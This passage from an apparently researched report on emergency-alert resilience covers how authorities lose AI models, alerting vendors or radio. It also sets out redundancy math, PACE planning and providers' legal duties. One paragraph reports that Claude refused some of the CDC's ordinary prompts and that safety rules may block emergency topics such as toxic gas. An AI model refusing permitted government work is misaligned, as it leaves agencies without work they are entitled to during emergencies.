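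A government can also make its agencies stop using an AI service that works and that they want to keep. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out.

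Many agencies took less than six months to act, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On the day of the president's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared platform. The government's personnel office blocked Claude "effective immediately". The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March, three days after the president's order, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Identifying dependencies and alternatives is far more useful before a service ends.

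Two other departments matter more for warnings. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, told staff to use firewalls to block all its users from Anthropic's tools. Offices in the Department of Commerce, which includes the Weather Service, removed the company's products in early March. It is not publicly known whether FEMA or the Weather Service used Claude for any alert-related work, so these events are evidence that access can end quickly, but not that the public was harmed.

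The cutoff lasted about a month for many agencies. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the order, and GSA (2026) said it was restoring Anthropic's models. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Agencies may still end their contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons, so the ruling does not guarantee access to Claude.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under more than one law. In a related case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of these designations on 25 September by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's ruling remained in effect. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Bot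 Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) dates the request to 13 October.

The order affected companies as well as agencies. One of Anthropic's business partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade groups told the court that their members might have to redesign products they sold to the government. A county that never signed a contract with an AI company could still lose a model this way if its alerting vendor also had federal customers and changed the product for all its customers.

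The case also showed that it matters where a model runs. The government had argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. The court found that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it had delivered it to the Defense Department's systems. A county that uses a model over the internet has no such protection from the company. But even running a copy on its own machines would not have exempted an agency from the president's order to stop using the technology wherever it ran.

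### Other ways to lose a model

On 11 December 2024, new monitoring software overloaded the machines that manage OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT failed for about four hours, and so did the API that other companies' products use to reach OpenAI's models. An employee who turned to ChatGPT because the county's drafting tool had stopped might therefore have found ChatGPT down too.

Heavy demand can slow a service or block some of its users without an outage. In March 2025 so many people used ChatGPT's new image generator that OpenAI temporarily limited how many pictures they could make. A hurricane in one state would probably not overload a company with more than a billion users. The county is more likely to exceed its own quota, which someone may have set for an ordinary week. A limit can also cut off a single answer, as Fadurudeen suspected had happened to his weather assistant.

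Companies also retire models. In 2025, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from its developer service. That August, it replaced the older models in ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users after complaints. A newer model is usually better overall, but it may respond differently to the same instructions. Staff who know what mistakes their drafting tool tends to make would have to learn the new model's mistakes, and they may not have time before the next storm.

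A working model can still refuse a particular task. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Emergency managers also write about subjects that can trigger safety rules, such as toxic gas and gunmen. A refusal might surprise them, because they may have used a model to draft dozens of flood warnings without ever asking it about a chemical attack.

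Sanctions are unlikely to affect an American county, but they are a more realistic threat to authorities abroad that rent American models. The closest precedent involves office software. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

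| How the service ends | Precedent | Notice | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | OpenAI, December 2024 | None | Other companies' models |
| Rate limit | ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Little or none | Some requests |
| Retirement | GPT-4.5, 2025 | Three months for developers | The company's newer models |
| Refusal | CDC, 2025 | None | Prompts on other subjects |
| Contract lapse | Weather Service translation, April 2025 | The agency knows the end date; the public may not | Warnings in English |
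| Sanctions | Nayara Energy, July 2025 | A few days | Services that the sanctions don't affect |
| Government order | Anthropic, February 2026 | Hours or days | Other companies' models |

Only the contract lapse is known to have overlapped with dangerous weather, and nobody measured its effect. No disaster has yet tested the other six in an agency's warning work.

### A hypothetical county six hours before landfall

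Suppose a hurricane will reach Heron County, an invented place on the Gulf Coast, at 9 p.m. The county sends its alerts in English, Spanish, Vietnamese and Haitian Creole. It uses one AI model to draft and translate these alerts, summarise radio traffic and answer the non-emergency phone line. At 3 p.m. the model stops responding.

Officials still have three alerts to send. At 3:30 they decide to evacuate the lowest streets, at 5:00 they open a second shelter because the first is full, and at 6:30 they decide to close the only bridge inland at 7:30.

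With the model, staff could draft, translate and check an alert in 10 minutes. Without it, they need 15 minutes to write the English version, and the one employee who speaks Spanish takes another 15 to translate it. For Vietnamese and Haitian Creole, the county has to call a telephone interpreting service that every other county on the coast is calling too, and those versions are ready an hour after the English one.

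The delays make little difference to the first alert, because people still have hours to leave, but they matter much more for the bridge closure. With the model, all four versions would have gone out at 6:40, 50 minutes before the bridge closed. Without it, the English version goes out at 6:45, the Spanish at 7:00, and the Vietnamese and Haitian Creole at 7:45, 15 minutes after the closure.

| Task | Effect of losing the model |
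|---|---|
| Choosing which streets to evacuate | Unaffected |
| Weather Service warnings in English | Unaffected |
| Sending a finished alert | Unaffected, if the software doesn't require a step by the model |
| Writing in English | Slower |
| Translating into Spanish | Slower, and dependent on one employee |
| Translating into Vietnamese and Haitian Creole | Stops until an interpreter is free |
| Summarising radio traffic | Stops; someone has to listen instead |
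| Answering the non-emergency line | Slower; dispatchers take the calls |

These times are made up, and a well-prepared county would do better. Storing translations before the storm, for instance, would remove most of the delay for messages that staff can predict. But an average delay would be a poor measure of the harm, because English speakers in this example lose five minutes, while some of their neighbours can no longer get out.

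Staff also have to guess how long the model will be unavailable. OpenAI's outage in December 2024 lasted about four hours. If this outage lasted as long, the model would return at about 7 p.m., half an hour after the last decision and too late to give most drivers time to cross. Someone who waited at 3:30 because they expected the model back in ten minutes would have made things worse. If a government order had caused the outage, staff would know that waiting was pointless.

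An employee might paste the English text into another company's assistant on a personal phone and have a Vietnamese version within a minute. That would probably help, even if it broke the county's rules, but nobody in the room could check the translation. The researchers in Austin had trouble with regional variations and with words that have no equivalent in another language. A mistake about which side of the bridge to be on could be worse than a late message.

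### Can't officials write the alerts themselves?

Officials sent alerts for decades without language models, which is the best argument against worrying about AI providers. Wireless alerts are short, and a trained person can write one in minutes. The longest delays in recent disasters, such as those in west Altadena and Kerr County, came from decisions that took hours, and faster drafting would not have shortened them. Most agencies still officially forbid generative AI, so many would have no approved drafting tool to lose.

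Staff can also get help that doesn't depend on a chatbot. In 2021 FEMA hired a team at the University at Albany to build the Message Design Dashboard, an online toolkit that uses a series of prompts to help writers include the content that researchers have found best at reducing the time people wait before acting. The team's leader, Jeannette Sutton, calls it "a game changer" in *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025), but she helped create it, so her praise is not independent evidence. Still, the toolkit addresses the same problem as an AI drafting tool, and FEMA's safety instructions, which Gonella and colleagues gave their model, are public.

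This argument is convincing for English alerts today. It may weaken as agencies use AI more, because staff who seldom write alerts get less practice, and managers may stop paying for work that a model does. Riecker (2025) raises this concern in *Generative AI in EM*. He says recent disaster reviews show that many emergency managers already misunderstand basic concepts. He also cites studies from MIT and from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, though these studies were not about emergency managers. An experienced official who uses a model to shorten a text may lose nothing, but a new employee who has never written an alert without one could struggle.

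The Weather Service's experience is better evidence, at least for translation. When Lilt's contract ended after about a year and a half, the agency paused translation instead of returning to doing it by hand. Perhaps managers expected a short gap and thought it wasn't worth reassigning people. But the agency had said manual translation was unsustainable, so it may no longer have had enough staff time to resume it.

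The lapse suggests that an organisation can lose the ability to do a job by hand within two years. But it also suggests that the agency was already struggling with translation before AI arrived, and that without Lilt it might have translated fewer warnings in 2024. Similarly, a county that had never issued an alert in Vietnamese before it bought a model would go back to issuing none if the model failed, though its Vietnamese-speaking residents may by then have stopped looking for warnings anywhere else.

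An agency can find it harder to restore a service it stopped funding than a skill its staff stopped practicing. Someone who hasn't written an alert for a year can relearn how in an afternoon's exercise, but a county that cancelled its interpreting contract to pay for software has to find the money and sign a new contract, which it can't do in the six hours before a hurricane.

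## What kind of redundancy works?

A backup helps most when it doesn't need whatever has failed. A county that buys a second alerting product gains little if both run in the same data centre or rely on the same employee to log in. A cruder channel that shares nothing with the first, such as a battery-powered siren, can add far more protection.

### Why a third channel may add little

Suppose a county has two ways to warn people, and each fails in 2 percent of emergencies. If the failures are independent, meaning that one channel's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing, both fail in 2 percent of 2 percent of emergencies, or one in 2,500.

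Suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared dependency, such as an internet line, that disables both at once. These shared failures occur in 0.2 percent of emergencies. The other nine-tenths are independent and coincide in about 0.03 percent. Both channels therefore fail in about 0.23 percent of emergencies, nearly six times as often as they would if all failures were independent.

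Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines beta (β) as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If a county has n channels and each fails with probability Q, the probability that they all fail is approximately:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The shared part, βQ, stays the same however many channels the county adds. The rest is the chance that every channel fails for its own reasons, which shrinks quickly as the number of channels, n, grows. With β at 0.1 and Q at 0.02, two channels give 0.002 + 0.018², or about 0.0023. A third channel with the same dependency lowers this only to 0.002 + 0.018³, or about 0.0020.

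| Channels | How often all of them fail | About one emergency in |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| Two with a shared dependency | 0.23% | 430 |
| Three with the same shared dependency | 0.20% | 500 |
| Two with a shared dependency, plus an independent one that fails 20% of the time | 0.05% | 2,150 |

The last row matters most to a county choosing what to buy. Adding an independent channel that fails in one emergency out of five leaves the county with about a quarter as many total failures as adding a much more reliable channel that shares the existing system's weakness.

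These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any real warning system. Rausand reports that a checklist in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, gives a beta between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and the devices they control, so a tenth is at the top of that range. Warning channels may share far more of their failures. Many counties lost phone calls and wireless alerts together in the CodeRED attack. Failures with a shared cause are also rare, which makes beta hard to estimate from experience. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to software in control systems and emphasises finding out what could make redundant software fail together.

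The model also simplifies by assuming that a shared cause disables every channel, when a cloud failure might stop only two out of three. An average such as 2 percent can also understate the risk in a severe storm, because the storm that makes a warning necessary may also destroy the equipment that carries it. Sledjeski and Bristow (2025) report in *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* that during Hurricane Helene, 74 percent of mobile sites in western North Carolina were down, and 90 percent in some counties. A mountain county should estimate its risk for a storm like Helene rather than for an average emergency.

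### Tracing what each channel needs

An authority can look for shared dependencies with a sheet of paper. Staff list their channels across the top and what each channel needs down the side, then look along each row for a name that appears more than once. Here is an example for Alder County, an invented county with 9,000 residents and one emergency manager.

| | Wireless alerts | Calls and texts | Facebook page | Sirens |
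|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Vendor A | Vendor A | Facebook | Siren controller |
| Login | Code sent to the manager's phone | Code sent to the manager's phone | Code sent to the manager's phone | None |
| Cloud | Vendor A's host | Vendor A's host | Meta's data centres | None |
| Network | Office broadband, then mobile towers | Office broadband, then phone networks | Office broadband, then residents' internet | County radio |
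| Power | Office and towers | Office, towers and exchanges | Office and residents' homes | Batteries |
| Staff | The manager | The manager | The manager | Any dispatcher |
| Route to IPAWS | Vendor A | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The login row shows a weakness that wouldn't appear in a list of suppliers. If the tower nearest the manager fails, the login code doesn't arrive and the manager can't get into three of the four channels, even though Vendor A, Facebook and IPAWS are all working. Buying from Vendor B wouldn't help if it sends its codes to the same phone. A physical security key and a second trained person would help, and both cost less than another contract.

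The cloud and network rows are harder to fill in. Sledjeski and Bristow point out that a line an emergency office buys from one phone company may run partly over another company's cables. A county that pays two companies can therefore still depend on cables in a single trench. Staff have to ask each supplier what it uses, but some suppliers won't know and others may refuse to answer.

A drill can answer some of these questions. Staff can unplug the office router and try to send a test message, or switch off the mains and see what the generator runs. They can also have someone else prepare an alert while the manager is away. The IPAWS row needs its own check because FEMA suspended access for authorities that used CodeRED. A county with a second product should confirm that it can already send through IPAWS, so that it doesn't have to request new credentials during an attack.

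### A PACE plan for a small county

Many agencies organise their communication methods in a PACE plan, which ranks them as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The approach came from the US military, according to the State of Indiana's *Communications PACE Planning*, a blank template for local agencies. The primary level is the everyday method and the alternate is its usual backup. Contingency methods take over if both fail, and emergency methods are the last resort.

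CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023) sets five tests for a PACE plan. The agency must have enough working equipment and trained people for every level, and the plan must state what triggers each move from one level to the next. Setting up a backup must not disrupt other work, and each backup must be able to carry the messages the agency needs to send. Finally, no backup may rely on the method that has failed, so email, Facebook and texting count as one level if they all use the same phone's data connection.

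Each fallback is usually slower and conveys less detail than the system it replaces. An official who would normally email a map may have to describe it over the radio while someone at the other end writes it down. Because the recipient has no quick way to ask a question, the sender needs a standard form that leaves nothing out.

Agencies mainly use PACE plans to keep their own people in touch, but public warnings need a different approach. A dispatcher notices when a colleague doesn't answer, but a county can't tell who missed a wireless alert. GAO's *Emergency Alerts* (2023), a federal audit of tsunami warnings, notes that these broadcasts are one-way, so no data show whether a person received one. It makes sense to try the PACE levels one at a time when sending an alert, but to deliver it through several channels at once. FEMA recommends using several channels at once and also advises planners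 to rank the alternatives in advance.

A plan for Alder County might look like this.

| Level | How the county sends a warning | What has to work | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The manager sends a wireless alert and phone calls through Vendor A | Broadband, login, Vendor A, IPAWS | Login fails twice, or no confirmation arrives within 5 minutes |
| Alternate | A neighbouring county sends the wireless alert through Vendor B | A phone line, the neighbour's staff, Vendor B, IPAWS | Nobody answers, or no confirmation arrives within 5 minutes |
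| Contingency | A dispatcher radios the state, which sends the alert and passes it to weather radio and local stations | The state's radio network and software, and the stations' transmitters | No confirmation arrives within 10 minutes, or phones and stations are down |
| Emergency | Dispatchers sound the sirens, and deputies and volunteers go from street to street | Batteries, fuel, open roads, people | Crews have covered every street |

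Someone who followed this table strictly could take 20 minutes to reach the last row, which is far too long in a flash flood. The plan should therefore tell dispatchers to sound the sirens and send deputies immediately if the danger is close, while the manager works through the other levels.

The time limits exist because people tend to keep retrying a familiar system. Sledjeski and Bristow also recommend that if a crew hears nothing from the control centre for an agreed time, it should carry out a set task or send someone to ask for instructions. In Alder County, a deputy in a valley might have standing permission to start evacuating people after half an hour without radio contact.

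The alternate level breaks CISA's advice never to use the same path twice, because both counties rely on IPAWS. It is still worth having because it protects against a failure of Vendor A, Alder's broadband or the manager's login. Sledjeski and Bristow accept a second phone company as an alternate for similar reasons, but want the contingency level to assume that the whole commercial network has failed. They accept satellite links as a contingency but not as a last resort. Satellites usually connect to the rest of the network through ground stations that need power and working lines, and a sudden rush of users could overload them.

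The plan also has to exist on paper. In Sledjeski and Bristow's exercise, emergency managers and utilities said they weren't sure their printed contact lists were complete, and some no longer kept any. A worksheet from PNNL, a US government laboratory, has space beside each contact for the date someone last updated it. Indiana's template has separate rows for sirens and mass notification, with a supplier and phone number for each level, so that staff know whom to call when their screens aren't working.

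### Comparing the fallbacks

No fallback is best on every measure. The ratings below are rough judgements, since prices and response times vary widely from place to place.

| Fallback | Whom it reaches | Speed | Cost to the authority | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second vendor | Registered contacts, and phones in the area if it connects to IPAWS | Minutes, if staff have practised | Another yearly contract and more training | Internet, power and the vendor's cloud |
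| State or neighbouring authority | Anyone its channels can reach in the area | Minutes, plus a call to agree the area and wording | Low: an agreement and regular drills | A way to contact it, and its own vendor |
| Cell broadcast | Compatible phones near a working tower | Very fast once sent | Software and training | IPAWS, and towers with power |
| Weather radio | People with a receiver, in range of a transmitter | Minutes | Low, unless it buys receivers for residents | Transmitters; receivers can run on batteries |
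| Local radio | Anyone listening | Fast if automatic, slower if a presenter reads it | Low; the station pays most of it | Power at the studio and transmitter |
| Sirens | Mostly people outdoors nearby | Very fast | High to install, plus maintenance | Batteries or mains power, and a link to set them off |
| Door-knocking | Every home that crews can get to | Hours for a whole town | Little equipment but many people | Open roads and fuel |

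An agreement with another authority probably offers the most protection for the money. Weld County could turn to its neighbour during the CodeRED shutdown because the two had arranged it years before. The partner should use a different vendor. The two authorities should also test the arrangement from the partner's end, because staff who have never drawn a target area in another county may not know its place names.

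Hurricane Helene showed that separate networks can fail together. North Carolina's emergency services had a state radio network as a backup to mobile phones. Sledjeski and Bristow report that parts of it also failed because its towers lost power and debris kept crews from refueling all the generators. The phone and radio networks had different owners and equipment, but both needed electricity, and keeping generators running depended on open roads. Larger fuel tanks or solar panels might have added more protection than a third network that relied on the same fuel trucks.

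After the Camp Fire, Paradise, California, used state and federal grants to install 21 warning sirens on fire-resistant towers, with batteries and solar charging, according to Graham. The sirens can also play spoken instructions, which reduces the risk of people misunderstanding a tone, as officials feared would happen on Maui. During tests, the town found that people couldn't always hear the sirens indoors, so it added plug-in devices for homes, with flashing lights for residents who are hard of hearing.

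GAO found in 2023 that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, had not assessed how well its weather radio signal covered populated areas at risk from tsunamis. A map in the audit shows coverage gaps in Alaska's Aleutian Islands. NOAA agreed to do the assessment. A family can check its own coverage by switching on a weather radio in the room where they sleep.

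Door-knocking takes the most work. Twenty teams spending three minutes at each door need two and a half hours to cover 1,000 homes. Deputies with loudspeakers cover ground faster but may not wake everyone. Door-knocking is also the only method in the table that brings a helper to a person who can't get downstairs, so planners should list those addresses first.

### Can a county still count on local radio?

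Local radio has become a less certain fallback since July 2025, when Congress withdrew nearly all federal funding for public radio and television. Commercial stations also carry emergency alerts, but some remote areas have few alternatives to public radio. Tami Graham, who runs KSUT in south-western Colorado, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Newsday that "the radio really is it" for people with poor mobile service.

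Most stations have survived so far. Folkenflik (2026) reports in *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* that federal money had made up 8 to 10 percent of the average public radio station's budget, and more at rural stations. More than 500 people in public media lost their jobs in the year after that funding ended, but donations rose sharply. KSUT avoided cuts and bought solar panels. WNIN in Evansville, Indiana, lost roughly half its budget when state and federal funding both ended. It laid off 20 percent of its staff but still expected to finish the year with a surplus.

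It's unclear how long the donations will last. The head of KCRW in Los Angeles told Folkenflik that they were already drifting back towards their old level. Beroza reports in *A Year After Defunding* that one station closed in December 2025, at least one rural region lost its over-the-air service, and stations are putting off repairs. Beroza writes for a campaign to restore the funding, and Folkenflik works for NPR, which also lost money, so both had some reason to emphasize the damage. That makes Folkenflik's account of stations recovering more convincing.

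Staff cuts and equipment failures weaken warnings in different ways. A station's alert equipment can relay an official message without staff, but a station needs people to read out road closures for days, as Blue Ridge Public Radio did after Helene. South Dakota Public Broadcasting laid off seven of its 11 journalists in 2025, although donations later let it rehire one. Radio Ink reported that it had won up to $3.4 million for alert equipment, transmitter upgrades and backup connections.

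That award came from the Next Generation Warning System, a grant programme that Congress created in 2022 and funded with $136 million over three years. FEMA supplied the money and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) passed it to stations. Payments were unreliable even before CPB closed. FEMA stopped reimbursing stations on 19 February 2025, when it owed them nearly $2 million, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. It later lifted the hold. On 18 August, CPB (2025) announced that it could no longer manage the programme, and WYSU (2025) reported that $96 million might never reach stations. Tom Yoder of KSJD, another Colorado station, told NPR (2025) that the programme sounded "dead in the water". He had already spent about half of a $55,000 grant.

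The programme survived, and FEMA (2025) offered $40 million that August to states and tribal nations. Public stations could no longer apply directly, according to Radio World's *FEMA Opens New Round of Warning System Grants*. TV Technology's *Congress Approves Funding for Public Broadcasting Emergency Educational Programs* reported that the House then passed a 2026 spending package with another $48 million.

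DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Next Generation Warning System Grant Program* (2026) planned only five to ten awards from that money, so most states will get nothing from this round. Recipients may pass money on with FEMA's approval, which leaves stations dependent on their state's priorities. Electric 94.9's *Washington County TN set to upgrade emergency alert systems with FEMA grant* (2026) reported that Tennessee was using a $10.6 million grant from the programme in October 2026 to help upgrade alerting in Washington County.

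The 2026 grants may also pay for work with NOAA to improve weather radio's signal and availability. But the same $48 million has to cover sirens, satellite links, streaming alerts, translation and training. The grants may help fill a local gap in coverage, but they don't provide a steady budget for the national network.

### Backups for AI services

An AI assistant can lose its model, its alert feed or both, so it needs a backup for each. The safest design gives the model as little to do as possible. Ordinary software can compare a user's location with the area in the CAP file to check whether the alert covers it. The model can then explain the alert, but if it stops working, the user still sees the official text.

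Official alert data are already available in many countries. Christian's *Voluntary public alerting is on the rise* describes hubs that collect official CAP alerts from around the world and publish them for anyone to use. Companies including Google, Apple, Microsoft and AccuWeather already relay official alerts. Christian proposes that AI assistants do the same without substantively changing the text, and show the most serious warnings even to users who haven't asked. An approximate location is often enough, so users wouldn't have to share their exact address.

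Christian runs the nonprofit behind one such service, so he has an interest in its wider use. His proposal could also create a new shared dependency if every assistant relied on the same hub. A company can reduce that risk by also reading national feeds directly and comparing them with the hub's data.

The software then has to handle alerts correctly. A CAP file states whether a message is real, an exercise or a test. A filter that blocks only messages marked "Test" would let an exercise through, so accepting only those marked "Actual" is safer. The software also has to process updates and cancellations, or it may keep showing an order officials have already lifted.

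Each answer should state when officials issued the alert and when the assistant last checked the feed. "Issued 3:25 a.m., checked 3:41 a.m." is much more informative than "latest update". If the last successful check was an hour ago, the assistant should say so and direct the user to the authority's own page or phone number.

A link to the official alert lets people check the assistant's explanation against the original. Christian cites a 2023 European standard that requires social media warnings to link to a permanent address for the CAP message. The assistant should still show the alert's text, since someone with a weak signal may receive a few sentences but be unable to load another page.

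Before an emergency, an authority that uses AI for translation can choose its most likely messages, such as an order to leave or a notice to boil water, and have a qualified translator check versions with blanks for the place and time. Ten messages in three languages come to 30 short texts. Street names can stay as they appear on the signs, which removes one source of error. But prepared text won't cover everything. A county may have a template for closing a bridge but none for a chemical leak that makes one side of the river unsafe.

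A second model protects against an outage at one company, a retired product or a government order against a single provider. It adds little if both models run on the same cloud, because one cloud outage could disable both, and it doesn't help if both rely on the same broken feed. Staff should test both models on the same set of past emergencies every few months, since a prompt that works well on one may produce a refusal or a much longer message on the other.

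If both models fail, staff still need a mode that works without any model. Alerting software should let them open a template, type in the details and send it, even while the translation or drafting feature is down. A public assistant should show the official alert with its time and a link. Fadurudeen's test supports giving a model live alerts, but it didn't compare answers with and without timestamps or try a backup model. The argument for timestamps and backup models is based on reasoning about how systems fail, so companies should test them by deliberately cutting off the feed and the model.

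### Cost, practice and conflicting messages

Cost is a serious objection to redundancy because many counties already struggle to pay for one alerting product. Cheap, independent fallbacks are better value than expensive ones similar to the main system. A small county can start with an agreement with a neighbouring county, a second login, a printed contact list and a few checked translations. Sirens make more sense where a flood or fire could arrive within minutes. A second vendor makes more sense where the county has enough staff to learn both products.

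Lack of practice may be a bigger problem than lack of equipment. In 2024 MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, brought together more than 200 people from 70 organisations for an exercise on cyberattacks against essential services. Sledjeski and Bristow report in MITRE's paper that participants often overestimated their backup plans and that most admitted their organisations rarely practised them. The exercise was classified, so outsiders can't examine the details, but the admission is credible because people have little reason to exaggerate their own lack of preparation.

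Sledjeski and Bristow suggest short weekly drills for every shift, such as calling a partner on the backup radio, in addition to larger exercises. These drills suit a small county because they take minutes and quickly expose an expired password or wrong number. Larger exercises can test wider failures. The *Private Sector Cyber Exercise Presentation* (2024) from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers, asked participants how they would warn the public if basic alert systems were down.

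Using more channels need not increase alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many. People often look for confirmation before they evacuate, and receiving the same order by phone, radio and siren provides it. They are more likely to start ignoring alerts if they receive them for three minor hazards in a week. Authorities can also run most backup drills inside the emergency office, without involving the public. The public will hear siren tests, so authorities should hold them at a regular, announced time.

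Conflicting messages are harder to avoid, because every extra person who retypes a warning can change it. One CAP file can supply several channels with the same text, but a neighbour who takes the details by phone has to retype them. Reading the area, instruction and expiry time back to the caller takes less than a minute and should catch most mistakes. Officials must also send any correction by every route the original took, which includes sending someone back to any street where deputies wrongly told people to leave.

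## What must providers do by law or contract?

US federal law does not require phone carriers, alerting vendors, social networks or AI companies to carry a county's evacuation order. Broadcasters must carry messages from the President but can choose whether to pass on a local order. The European Union and Canada place a firmer duty on mobile carriers. Where no law applies, a provider's duties to an authority depend on their contract.

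### American carriers may leave

Congress made wireless alerts voluntary for carriers in the Warning, Alert, and Response Network (WARN) Act of 2006. Under *Federal Communications Commission duties*, the act's text in the U.S. Code, a carrier that participates must follow the FCC's technical rules and may not charge extra for alerts. It can later withdraw "without regulatory penalty or forfeiture" if it first notifies the affected subscribers in writing. Those subscribers may then cancel their service without a fee.

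The act also protects carriers from lawsuits. A carrier that takes part and meets its obligations is not liable to its customers for harm from a "failure to transmit" an alert. Choosing not to take part is not by itself grounds for liability either. This protection probably helps explain why all the major carriers joined a voluntary scheme, but it leaves a customer who never got an alert with little recourse. It covers claims by subscribers and users, so it may not block a claim like Maui County's that carriers failed to tell officials about outages.

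Public television stations have less choice, because the act required the FCC to make them install equipment that helps carriers distribute alerts. The PBS Warn feed, which a Los Angeles County official was checking during the Palisades Fire, grew out of that requirement.

In August 2025 the FCC asked whether voluntary participation makes officials less confident that alerts will arrive, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *FCC Considers Significant Overhaul of Nation's Alert and Warning Systems* (2025). The agency probably couldn't require participation without Congress, because the act lets carriers choose whether to participate.

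### What broadcasters must do

Under the Emergency Alert System's rules, radio and television stations, cable systems, satellite services and video providers that use phone lines or fibre must keep alert equipment working and carry a national message from the President. Carrying that message is the strictest duty in American alerting, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no President has ever sent one through IPAWS in an emergency.

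In June 2026, the FCC ordered broadcasters to replace default passwords, install security updates promptly and put alert equipment behind a firewall. It gave them 60 days from the order's official publication to comply. Attackers had broken into several stations' equipment and broadcast alert tones along with racist and promotional material. REC Networks, which advocates for small stations, had found 730 servers where anyone on the internet could reach the login page of an alert device.

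The FCC had proposed much more in 2022, including requiring broadcasters and carriers to declare each year that they had a cybersecurity plan. It dropped that idea after stations objected to the cost. It also left carriers out of the new rules because nobody had reported a successful attack on wireless alerts. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of how well carriers would withstand a determined attacker.

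Neither set of rules would have stopped the CodeRED attack, which hit an alerting vendor. The FCC regulates alert delivery and treats IPAWS as FEMA's responsibility.

### FEMA's agreement is with the county

FEMA controls access to IPAWS through agreements with alerting authorities, but it cannot force an authority to join. FEMA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2024) with Fort Bend County, Texas, for example, requires each side to tell the other "immediately" about a security incident. Whoever finds the problem must report on it within five business days. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, or at once if an incident requires it. The agreement expires after three years at most, and the county loses access unless both sides renew it.

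The county must send a practice message every month. Under this agreement, FEMA may suspend the county after two missed months, although the agency's general guidance, *Alerting Authorities*, sets the limit at three. A county should assume the stricter limit applies.

FEMA's agreement with Fort Bend County lists about 20 features that FEMA expects of the county's software, including error checks before a message is sent, confirmation that the software is connected to IPAWS, and round-the-clock technical support. But the software vendor, Everbridge, does not sign the agreement. If the software falls short, the agreement gives FEMA a remedy against the county, which could immediately lose access to IPAWS because of its contractor's failure. The county would then have to rely on its own contract with Everbridge for any remedy against the company.

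FEMA's *Instructions for Organizations Applying for Access to IPAWS-OPEN* does require the software's developer to have signed one agreement with FEMA, which covers testing. The public body applying for access is still responsible for enforcing the rules on its own use of the gateway.

Congress tried to close this gap with a law passed in December 2019, which led FEMA to start work on a certification programme for alerting software. Hagood's *Software Certification Program* (2024) described the programme as still under development. Testers would examine each product's security, its control over who can log in and its safeguards against inaccurate alerts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System* (2026) still listed the certification programme among those FEMA had "taken steps to develop".

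Certification might have caught the flaw in Genasys's software that let a local alert go to all of Los Angeles County, but only if testers had interrupted the network while the software was sending the target area. The flaw did not appear in normal use.

### Platforms and AI companies

Companies that run social networks, search engines and AI assistants may connect to FEMA's feed of public alerts if they sign an agreement, but no federal law requires them to connect. They have no duty to display an alert, keep a county's page open or supply an AI model during a hurricane. Someone harmed by an assistant's false reassurance would have to rely on general law, such as negligence or consumer protection, and show that the answer caused the harm.

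AI companies' terms put much of the responsibility on the customer. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure or essential government services without human review. Under those terms, a county could use OpenAI's model to draft an evacuation order if an employee checked the draft. Google Cloud's terms have long barred "high risk activities", meaning uses in which a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death or injury, such as air traffic control or life support. A county that couldn't send an alert without Google's model might fall under that ban, so its lawyers should ask Google about this before a disaster.

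In their terms, providers also promise little about availability. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to consumers "as is", without guaranteeing that it will be accurate or uninterrupted. Business customers can buy stronger commitments, such as 99.9 percent availability, but that still allows almost nine hours of failure a year, which could all fall on the day of a flood.

Providers promise different amounts of notice before ending a service. OpenAI's consumer terms promised advance notice before discontinuing a service but did not set a minimum period. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 required 30 days' notice if the company ended an agreement without cause, and its policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Sixty days is enough to test a replacement outside hurricane season, but the notice period could begin in August and end at the height of the season. Providers can suspend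 a customer much faster for breaking their rules, and they revise their terms often, so an agency needs the important promises in a signed contract.

### Europe, Canada and Australia

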